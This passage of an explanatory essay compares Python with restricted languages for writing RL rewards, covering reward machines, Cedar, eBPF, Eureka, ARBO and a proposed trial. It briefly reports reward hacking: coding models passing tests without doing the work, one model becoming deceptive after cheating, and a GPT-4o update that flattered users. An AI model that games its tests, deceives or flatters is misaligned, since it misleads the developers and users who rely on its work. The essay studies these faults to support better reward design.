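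Faster learning gives people a reason to avoid very powerful languages. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack to reward machines. A stack is a memory that returns the most recently stored item first. With it, an agent in a maze can earn a reward for finding treasure and retracing its steps, however long the path. But the agent has to learn what to do for every possible content of the stack. With four directions and up to ten stored moves, there are (4¹¹ − 1) / 3, or about 1.4 million, possible contents.

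If the agent sees only the top move on the stack, there are just five possibilities, including an empty stack, and in the maze the top move is all it needs. Varricchione and colleagues give a test for whether a limited view is enough, though in practice the test requires a cap on the size of the stack. The number of possibilities can also explode in machines with counters, which have no equivalent of looking only at the top. A user who asks for more memory in the language may therefore have to wait longer for the agent to learn. Users who ask for Python in a grader notice no such delay.

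Maintainers of training libraries could supply this incentive by building experience reuse into their standard algorithms. They would pay for the engineering, and users would pay for the extra computing. Robotics groups that train on real hardware would gain the most. Other groups would need a version of experience reuse that works with PPO or GRPO.

### A platform that accepts only one language

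CSS became popular because browsers read it. Amazon's Cedar, a language for deciding who may do what in a piece of software, has a similar advantage on a smaller scale. Amazon released it as open source in 2023, and its Verified Permissions service accepts rules only in Cedar. A hospital might write:

```
permit (
    principal in Group::"nurses",
    action == Action::"readRecord",
    resource
)
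when { resource.ward == principal.ward };
```

This lets nurses read the records of patients on their own ward. Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, and a `forbid` rule overrides every `permit`.

Cedar leaves out loops, user-written functions, regular expressions and calls to outside services, so a tool can translate a set of rules into a logical formula and give it to a solver. If an administrator deletes the last line of the rule, the tool can search for a request that the new rules allow but the old ones denied. It might find that a nurse from ward 3 can now read a record from ward 5. If no such request exists, the tool can prove it. The questions about the email grader had the same form, such as whether any answer with a wrong address can earn more than 0.5.

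Cedar has grown, but slowly. Its designers have added a test for a resource's type, support for dates and durations, and tags that rules can look up by name. They first allowed multiplication only by a constant, and later between any two numbers. With these additions, the problems given to the solver are still solvable, at least in principle. Amazon also keeps a mathematical model of Cedar in Lean, the proof language described earlier. Its engineers have said that they don't release a version until the model and its proofs are up to date, so a new feature takes additional work before users see it.

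Developers can still bypass Cedar's restrictions because its rules can refer to facts that the application supplies with each request, such as the time or the user's location. A developer can compute the whole decision in Python, supply it as a fact called `allowed`, and write one rule that permits every request for which `allowed` is true. Developers can bypass a restricted reward language the same way, by supplying a finished reward as a measurement called `score`.

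The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has a longer history with a restricted language. Through a system called eBPF, administrators can load small programs into the kernel, for example to filter network traffic. A checker called the verifier examines each program first. It rejects any program for which it can't establish that the program will finish and will touch only the memory it is allowed to. Over the years, the kernel's developers have loosened the rules:

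| Year | What the kernel accepted |
|---|---|
| 2014 | Programs of up to 4,096 instructions that never jump backwards, and so have no loops |
| 2018 | Functions within a program that call one another |
| 2019 | Loops that the verifier can follow to the end, within a budget of a million examined instructions |
| 2021 | Calls to selected functions elsewhere in the kernel |
| 2022 | A built-in loop of up to about 8 million rounds, which the verifier doesn't have to follow round by round |
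| 2024 | A large block of memory in which programs can build their own data structures |

Each change let people write useful programs that the verifier had previously rejected. Programs are still formally guaranteed to finish, but the guarantee is less useful than it was. Two of the built-in loops, one inside the other, can run for about 70 trillion rounds. At a nanosecond per round, that takes nearly 20 hours, which is as bad for a kernel as hanging.

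eBPF never had a complete monopoly, because an administrator can load a kernel module written in C instead. But a mistake in a module can crash the whole machine, and many companies don't allow unapproved modules on their servers. The verifier's restrictions were the price of a much safer way in.

The owners of the two languages had different things to protect. The kernel's developers needed programs to be safe to run, so they could allow loops once the verifier could check them. They hadn't promised that anyone could work out what a program was for. Amazon advertises that users can find out what a set of rules allows, so a feature the solver couldn't handle would damage the product. How restricted a reward language stays would probably depend on what its platform promises. If the platform promised only that reward code can't crash the servers, it would end up with Python under resource limits,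 as OpenAI's did.

Such a platform needs something that users can't easily get elsewhere. A cloud company that sells reinforcement learning could try this, but OpenAI and Microsoft were in that position and both offered Python. Unlike a kernel, they could run customers' code in a separate sandbox, so they didn't need to understand it. Bonsai had its own language, Inkling, but still let customers write rewards by hand. The organisers of a popular benchmark may have a better chance, since people who want a comparable score must accept the benchmark's terms. This already helps BDDL gain acceptance as a language for success conditions. The organisers would have to write and maintain the checker, and participants would lose some freedom to shape their rewards. Many participants would shape them in private anyway, unless the organisers also ran the training.

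### The cost of errors

Someone who loses enough money to faulty rewards might insist on rewards that a tool can check. AI companies have reported such faults. OpenAI said in March 2025 that models it was training to write software had learned to pass tests without doing the work. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks in training also behaved deceptively in unrelated situations.

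The companies responded by repairing the tests, using other models to monitor behaviour, and changing the instructions and penalties used in training. This was sensible, because most of the faults were in measurement. Models were rewarded for passing the tests, as intended, but they could pass by cheating. A restricted language that took "all tests pass" as a predicate would have rewarded the same cheating.

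Another case is more favourable to analysis. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter users. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI didn't publish the formula, but an example with invented numbers shows what a tool could have contributed. Suppose the main reward and the user ratings both run from 0 to 1, and the ratings have a weight of 0.4. An honest answer gets 0.8 from the main reward and 0.4 from the ratings, for a total of 0.96. A flattering answer gets 0.6 and 1, for a total of 1. Before training, a tool could report that the ratings can reverse the main reward's ranking of two answers if their main rewards differ by less than 0.4. It couldn't predict that users would reward flattery. OpenAI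 announced more testing and a stricter launch process as remedies, but didn't mention how it writes rewards.

Formal mathematics is the one field where errors have clearly led people to demand this kind of check, as with the audits of Lean proofs described earlier. But Lean has an exact standard for a valid proof, and no such standard exists for a helpful answer or a smooth drive.

Neither the European Union's AI Act nor California's law on frontier AI requires developers to write rewards in a restricted language. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to document, among other things, what a model is designed to optimise for, but a few paragraphs of prose can satisfy this. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but lets them choose the form of the reward.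 American insurers need not inspect how a model was trained, because since January 2026 they have been able to use standard wording that excludes harm from generative AI from general liability policies.

No laboratory, customer, insurer or regulator seems to have publicly required rewards that a tool can analyse. This lack of demand is easier to understand given that such a requirement would have prevented few of the reported faults.

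Fear of errors has led programmers in the car industry to accept a restricted language. Since 1998, carmakers and their suppliers have used MISRA C, a set of rules that removes risky features from the programming language C. For example, the rules forbid functions that call themselves, because these can use up a small computer's memory. ISO 26262, the car industry's main safety standard for electronics, strongly recommends using a restricted subset of a language. Suppliers can break many of the MISRA C rules if they document and justify each exception, and these exceptions are much like the marked extension points described earlier. Engineers accept these restrictions because a carmaker can refuse their parts.

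These rules apply to the software that runs in the car. A reward function runs only during training, perhaps years before, and the car contains just the resulting network. Carmakers who wanted to examine the reward would have to extend their requirements to how suppliers train their systems.

AI laboratories are in the best position to start, because they buy many training environments from outside companies and suffer directly when a model learns from a bad one. A laboratory could require each supplier to declare the range of every measurement, list the code that sets reward amounts, and show that no partial credit can outweigh the main goal. Suppliers would probably charge for the extra work. To judge whether the price was worth paying, the laboratory could first review the faulty environments it has already bought and count how many faults the declarations would have exposed.

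## Do language models that write rewards favour Python or restricted languages?

People stay with Python largely because of its libraries, their existing code and their familiarity with it. Familiarity should matter less when a language model writes the reward, because a model can follow a notation explained in its prompt. In published systems, the developers, not the model, choose the language and specify it in the instructions. For dense rewards, the best-known systems use Python.

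### How a model designs a reward

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, set the pattern that later systems follow. They gave GPT-4 a description of a task and the source code of its simulator, without any existing reward, and asked for a reward function in Python. The rest is a loop:

1. The model writes 16 candidate functions.
2. Software trains an agent on each candidate that runs, and scores the agent on a fixed measure of the task, such as its success rate.
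3. The software keeps the best candidate and summarises how each of its terms changed during training.
4. The model reads the summary and writes 16 new versions.

Eureka's five rounds produce 80 candidate rewards. The resulting rewards matched or beat those written by researchers on all nine standard Isaac Gym tasks and on 15 of 20 tasks for a pair of robot hands. That is 24 of 29 tasks, or 83 percent, so the paper's headline claim that Eureka "outperforms" experts on 83 percent of tasks seems to count ties. Eureka picked its rewards with the same measure used in the comparison, which gave it an advantage, but the training settings had been tuned to suit the human rewards.

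One of the printed examples, for a robot hand turning an object, ends up as

reward = 0.5 · rotation + 0.3 · closeness − 0.2 · spin penalty.

The reward does arithmetic on whole arrays at once, like the TorchScript rewards that came with Isaac Gym. It has no loops, and each term lies between 0 and 1. A restricted language with weighted sums, exponentials and thresholds could express it if other code supplied the positions and speeds.

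The spin penalty as printed is also wrong. Above a speed of 0.5 it equals exp(−5 · (speed − 0.5)), so it shrinks as the object spins faster. The agent loses about 0.12 per step at a speed of 0.6 and about 0.001 at 1.5. Ma and colleagues print this term to show how the search can improve a reward, but a search that scores rewards only by how the trained agent performs does not select against a faulty term that does little harm. A tool could catch the fault by checking whether the penalty grows with speed, and a ready-made "penalise above a limit" term would have prevented it.

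Later systems kept Python but changed how the search works. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) arranges candidate rewards in a tree. The model extends a promising branch by changing a reward's structure, changing its weights, borrowing terms from high-scoring rewards, reviewing the steps that led to it, or trying something different. If a function crashes, the model receives the error message and repairs the code. The repaired code may no longer match the model's written plan, so RF-Agent includes a step to realign the two. The same mismatch can mislead anyone who reviews a machine-written reward by reading the model's explanation.

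Li, Tan and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Scripted Search*, let the model run the search itself. Their agent, ARBO, has a command line, a complete record of past attempts and its own notes. It writes files called `reward1.py`, `reward2.py` and so on, then submits them for training. On ten two-handed tasks, with 128 candidates each and the same language model throughout, the best rewards produced these average success rates:

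| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| Reward for success only | 1.4% |
| RF-Agent | 70.7% |
| Eureka | 79.2% |
| ARBO | 91.8% |

The first row shows that these tasks need dense rewards. RF-Agent performed worse than Eureka here, but Gao and colleagues found the opposite, so the ranking of search methods probably depends a good deal on the model and the settings.

### What ARBO's contract restricts

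ARBO's instructions refer to a "reward contract" for each task. The published template leaves a blank for the contract itself, but the rules around the blank are explicit:

- The agent may edit only the files that the task names, and the simulator code is read-only.
- The reward may use the state variables that the task file lists, with their shapes and units.
- The agent may not edit or reimplement the measure of success.
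- Every file uses up one training run from the budget, even if it crashes.
- Training and scoring happen where the agent's tools can't reach them.

None of these rules limits loops, memory, operators or imports. They create an extension point where the agent writes general-purpose code, and they limit the resources the search can use. They protect the measure of success rather than restricting the code. On the two-handed tasks, that measure is a yes-or-no condition on distances and orientations, which a restricted language could easily state.

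A bad dense reward mostly wastes a training run, provided the success condition covers everything people care about. If the condition leaves something out, the search may well select rewards that exploit the omission, and each of the 128 candidates is another chance for this to happen. Li, Tan and Wang acknowledge that an agent can score well through unnatural movements, which ARBO's text records wouldn't show. In searches like these, a restricted language may therefore be more useful for the success condition than for the dense reward.

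### The case for Python

Models have seen far more Python than any reward language. They also remove much of the labour that short specifications save. Microsoft's hand-written reward for the ball on a plate took about 40 lines and the Inkling goal took six. That difference matters to a person who has to type and maintain the code, but ARBO reads and writes about 200,000 tokens for each candidate, so another 34 lines would make almost no difference.

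Ma and colleagues also compared Eureka with L2R, a restricted alternative that uses two prompts. The first has a model describe the desired motion by filling in a template. The second has a model turn that description into code that calls reward terms from a fixed list and sets their parameters. L2R did about as well as Eureka on simple tasks such as balancing a pole, but much worse on the two-handed ones.

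During the search in Eureka's example, the model raised a constant from 20 to 30, replaced a distance with an exponential of the distance, and added the spin penalty. L2R could have changed the constant, but it could have made the other two changes only if someone had already put those terms on its fixed list.

The restriction may not be why L2R lost. Ma and colleagues built its list from parts of the human-written rewards where they could, and the human-written rewards did better than L2R with some of the same parts. L2R also had 16 attempts per run and received no training results, while Eureka had 80 and received results after every round. The comparison therefore mixes the effects of restriction and feedback. Letting a model revise L2R's weights after training would separate them.

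### Does a fixed menu prevent errors?

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, measured how often rewards written by language models fail to run. They compared L2R with Eureka, with Text2Reward, which writes Python in a single attempt, and with their own method, CARD, which revises its Python after feedback. The simulated robot tasks came from Meta-World and ManiSkill2.

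| Method | All 12 tasks | Meta-World | ManiSkill2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2R | 6% | 2% | 11% |
| Text2Reward | 48% | 48% | 47% |
| Eureka | 17% | 24% | 10% |
| CARD | 12% | 7% | 18% |

Sun and colleagues credit L2R's low failure rate to its fixed terms, since the model only has to choose coefficients. The Meta-World results fit this explanation. On ManiSkill2, however, L2R failed about as often as Eureka. L2R's rates there correspond to 12 failures in 192 attempts, five of them on one task, opening a cabinet drawer.

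The figures for the three methods that write unrestricted Python also vary widely, from 12 to 48 percent, so prompts and feedback seem to matter at least as much as the restriction. Text2Reward's typical failures were undefined variables and code that ignored the required template. CARD's prompt labels each variable with its type, which should reduce both kinds of failure. The figures for Eureka and CARD include revised functions, while those for L2R and Text2Reward cover only first attempts, so the two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable.

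L2R's menu also relied on human work. Sun and colleagues built its terms from the experts' own rewards, in which people had already decided what to measure and how. They say this let L2R perform about as well as those rewards.

A reward function that crashes wastes less time and compute than one that runs but rewards the wrong behaviour, which wastes at least one full training run, and more if nobody notices. If 48 percent of attempts crash, a system needs 1.9 attempts on average to get a function that runs, compared with 1.06 if 6 percent crash. The tests used a GPT-4 model from late 2023, and current models probably write code that crashes less often.

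CARD can check any Python function for this kind of error. It applies a revised reward to recordings of earlier successes and failures, and skips training unless the successes mostly receive more reward per step. It compares rewards per step because failed attempts tend to last longer and so accumulate more in total. But an agent in training maximises the total, so the check can approve a reward that gives failures more in total than successes.

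In the example of the robot carrying a cup, with a weight of 0.1, a robot that stood still for 200 steps received a total reward of 20, and one that delivered the cup on step 50 received 15. Delivering the cup gave more reward per step (0.3, against 0.1 for standing still), so CARD's check would approve this reward, even though standing still gives a higher total without discounting. The calculation from declared ranges found the fault without any recordings.

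Such checks save more time when a search tries many rewards. On ARBO's two-handed tasks, training one candidate took about an hour on average, so 128 candidates took about 128 hours of training, some of it in parallel. Rejecting a tenth of the candidates as bad before training would save about 13 of those hours per task. After training, ARBO gives its agent a record of each reward term over time, partly to reveal terms that dominate the rest. A tool given the range of each term could often flag dominant terms before training.

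### How well do models write reward machines?

Language models mostly don't struggle with reward machines, at least on small tasks, even though few people have ever written one. This suggests that unfamiliar notation is not a serious obstacle.

In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li and colleagues asked two OpenAI models to turn English descriptions into reward machines for a grid of coloured triangles and circles. The prompt explained the notation in a paragraph and listed the five available predicates. Each model tried each of four tasks five times, and the researchers checked the results by hand. o3 was right every time, while GPT-4o was right every time on three tasks and never on the fourth.

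In that fourth task, the agent has to visit six objects, both red ones before any blue one and both blue ones before any green one. The correct machine has ten states and 18 transitions: twelve that mark progress and six that end the episode when the agent visits a colour too early. Each of GPT-4o's five machines looked sensible but had exactly one wrong transition, so it gave the wrong reward in some situations.

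*RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model, with ten runs on each of twelve tasks, including robot manipulation and collecting objects in a 3D world. The model had to invent the predicates as well as the machine. In 114 of the 120 runs, its machine was equivalent to one written by an expert, meaning that both give the same reward for every possible sequence of predicates. The other six machines were malformed. When the researchers supplied the predicates, all 120 machines were correct.

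Reward machines have a clear advantage over Python because a program can decide whether any two that use the same predicates are equivalent. Rice's theorem rules out a program that can do this for any two Python functions. A checker can also reject a malformed machine immediately and prompt the model to try again.

A valid but wrong machine, like those from GPT-4o, is harder to catch because there is usually no expert version to compare it with. A designer could have two different models write the machine, then use a tool to find the shortest sequence that the two machines handle differently. For the six objects, the tool might report that one machine ends the episode when the agent goes from a red triangle to a blue circle, while the other continues. A person could decide which is right in seconds, without reading 18 transitions. However, the tool would miss any mistake that both models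 made.

Both teams used machines written by people for their main experiments, and neither trained its agents on the machines that the models wrote. GPT-4o and o3 also received unusually exact descriptions, which stated which step earns the reward and when the episode ends. Turning a vague request into such a description may be harder than writing the machine.

### Where people had to step in

Creus Castanyer and colleagues did train agents on machines that a model had written. On three difficult grid tasks involving keys, doors and obstacles, their agents came close to the maximum reward, while the methods they compared made no progress. One model wrote each machine and another criticised it over several rounds. A person could replace the critic, and did so for three groups of tasks:

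| Task | Problem | What the person did |
|---|---|---|
| Unlock a door and pick up a box | The machine ignored the possibility of dropping the key | Asked for a transition for losing the key |
| Find a key in a corridor of rooms | Too few intermediate rewards | Suggested rewarding doors crossed or rooms entered |
| Meta-World robot arm | The agent grasped the object and then stopped | Rescaled the amounts |

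On Meta-World the events were right and the amounts were wrong, a fault that restricting the language wouldn't prevent.

Open-weight models also wrote reward machines for 1,000 small tasks, and another language model judged whether the machines were correct. Larger models did better. One of them, Mistral-Small, was better at writing valid machines than at writing correct Python for the labelling functions. This is evidence against the idea that Python is always easier for models, but it doesn't show that they prefer reward machines, because the two jobs differ in difficulty. Nobody corrected any of the 1,000 machines by hand, and a model's judgement is weaker evidence than an equivalence test.

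The best argument for restriction comes from a mistake that this process missed. Creus Castanyer and colleagues argue that their extra rewards leave the best behaviour unchanged if no loop in the machine has a positive total and the final reward outweighs everything the agent can earn without finishing. They state that all their machines meet the loop condition, but their printed Meta-World machine doesn't, because the loop described earlier gives a reward of 0.20 on every lap. If the listing matches the code they ran, both the critic model and the person who had adjusted the amounts missed the loop. A language that a tool can analyse helps catch such mistakes only if someone runs the tool.

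The measurements a reward machine relies on can still be the weakest part of the system. Parac, Ardon and colleagues replaced hand-written labelling functions with a model that looks at camera images and decides which predicates are true. This worked much better than asking the same model to judge the whole task. When the task was to put a cube in a drawer, agents succeeded 87 percent of the time, compared with at most 6 percent for the two methods that relied on whole-task judgements. But when the robot had to close and lock a drawer and a window, agents using the same reward machine succeeded 53 percent of the time with the model's labels and 97 percent with perfect ones.

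### Letting free code help without changing the goal

The dense reward that Parac, Ardon and colleagues used suggests a compromise. Their vision model estimates how close the agent is to the next step of the task. The software combines this estimate with the reward machine into a value V, and adds

γ · V(new state) − V(old state)

to the reward at each step. This is the same form of extra reward as the one that Toro Icarte and colleagues calculated from the machine alone. Suppose V is 0.2 far from the cup and 0.6 next to it. Ignoring discounting, the agent gains 0.4 by approaching the cup and loses 0.4 by moving away again, so it can't profit from going back and forth.

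A restricted language could therefore accept any Python function for V, as long as the software does the subtraction. The guarantee requires V to depend only on the current state, including the reward machine's state, and to count as zero when the episode ends. A badly written V could slow learning, but it couldn't change which behaviour earns the most reward. A model could search over versions of V as freely as Eureka searches over whole rewards, while the goal stayed in a form that a tool could check.

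This wouldn't cover every dense reward. A lasting preference, such as using less energy or moving smoothly, is meant to change the best behaviour, so it belongs in the restricted part with a declared weight. The guarantee can also conflict with performance. Li and colleagues accepted weaker theoretical guarantees by leaving γ out of the formula, because their agents learned much better without it. In tests by Parac, Ardon and colleagues, adding the vision model's estimate sometimes sped up early learning but didn't much change the final success rate. None of these teams tried a search like Eureka's or ARBO's over V alone.

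### A trial that would decide it

For dense rewards on hard control tasks, the evidence favours Python, though mainly because nobody has given a restricted language the same feedback and number of attempts. For goals that involve doing things in order or following a rule, models already write reward machines accurately, and tools can check those machines in ways they can't check Python. Language models have therefore weakened the objection that restricted languages are hard to write, but they haven't given practitioners who are happy with Python much reason to switch.

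A fair trial would use the same model, tasks and number of training runs, and vary only what the model may write:

- **Free Python**, as in ARBO.
- **A restricted core in Python syntax**, with states, transitions, and weighted terms with declared ranges. Outside functions could supply only measurements.
- **The same core in a new notation**, which the model would learn from the prompt.

Comparing the two versions of the core would show whether unfamiliar notation worsens results. Comparing free Python with the core in Python syntax would show how much the restriction itself worsens them. Half of the tasks should be two-handed, where free code has done best, and half should require following a sequence or a rule, such as carrying a cup without crossing a wet floor. With ten tasks and 128 candidates per task in each of the three conditions, the trial would need 3,840 training runs of roughly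 an hour each.

The trial should also test how well reviewers catch faults. Researchers would plant the same faults in all three versions, such as a loop the agent can repeat to collect more reward each time, or a penalty that shrinks when it should grow. Reviewers would have ten minutes to accept or reject each reward. Reviewers of the restricted versions would get an analyser, and everyone could consult an AI model, since people reviewing Python would do that in practice.

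If reviewers miss 30 percent of faults in Python and 20 percent in a restricted version, the trial would need about 290 reviews of faulty rewards per version for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Thirty reviewers per version could do this if each reviewed ten faulty rewards and ten sound ones, which would take each of them just over three hours. The trial would need more reviewers if some were much better than others at finding faults.

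Python would be the better choice if rewards written in it produced clearly better agents and reviewers caught as many faults in them as in the restricted core. If the restricted core's agents came within a few points of Python's and reviewers missed a third fewer faults, the restricted core would be better. The researchers should also count how often the model calculates an entire reward inside a measurement function, because a search that selects only for results would favour that shortcut whenever it produced better agents.
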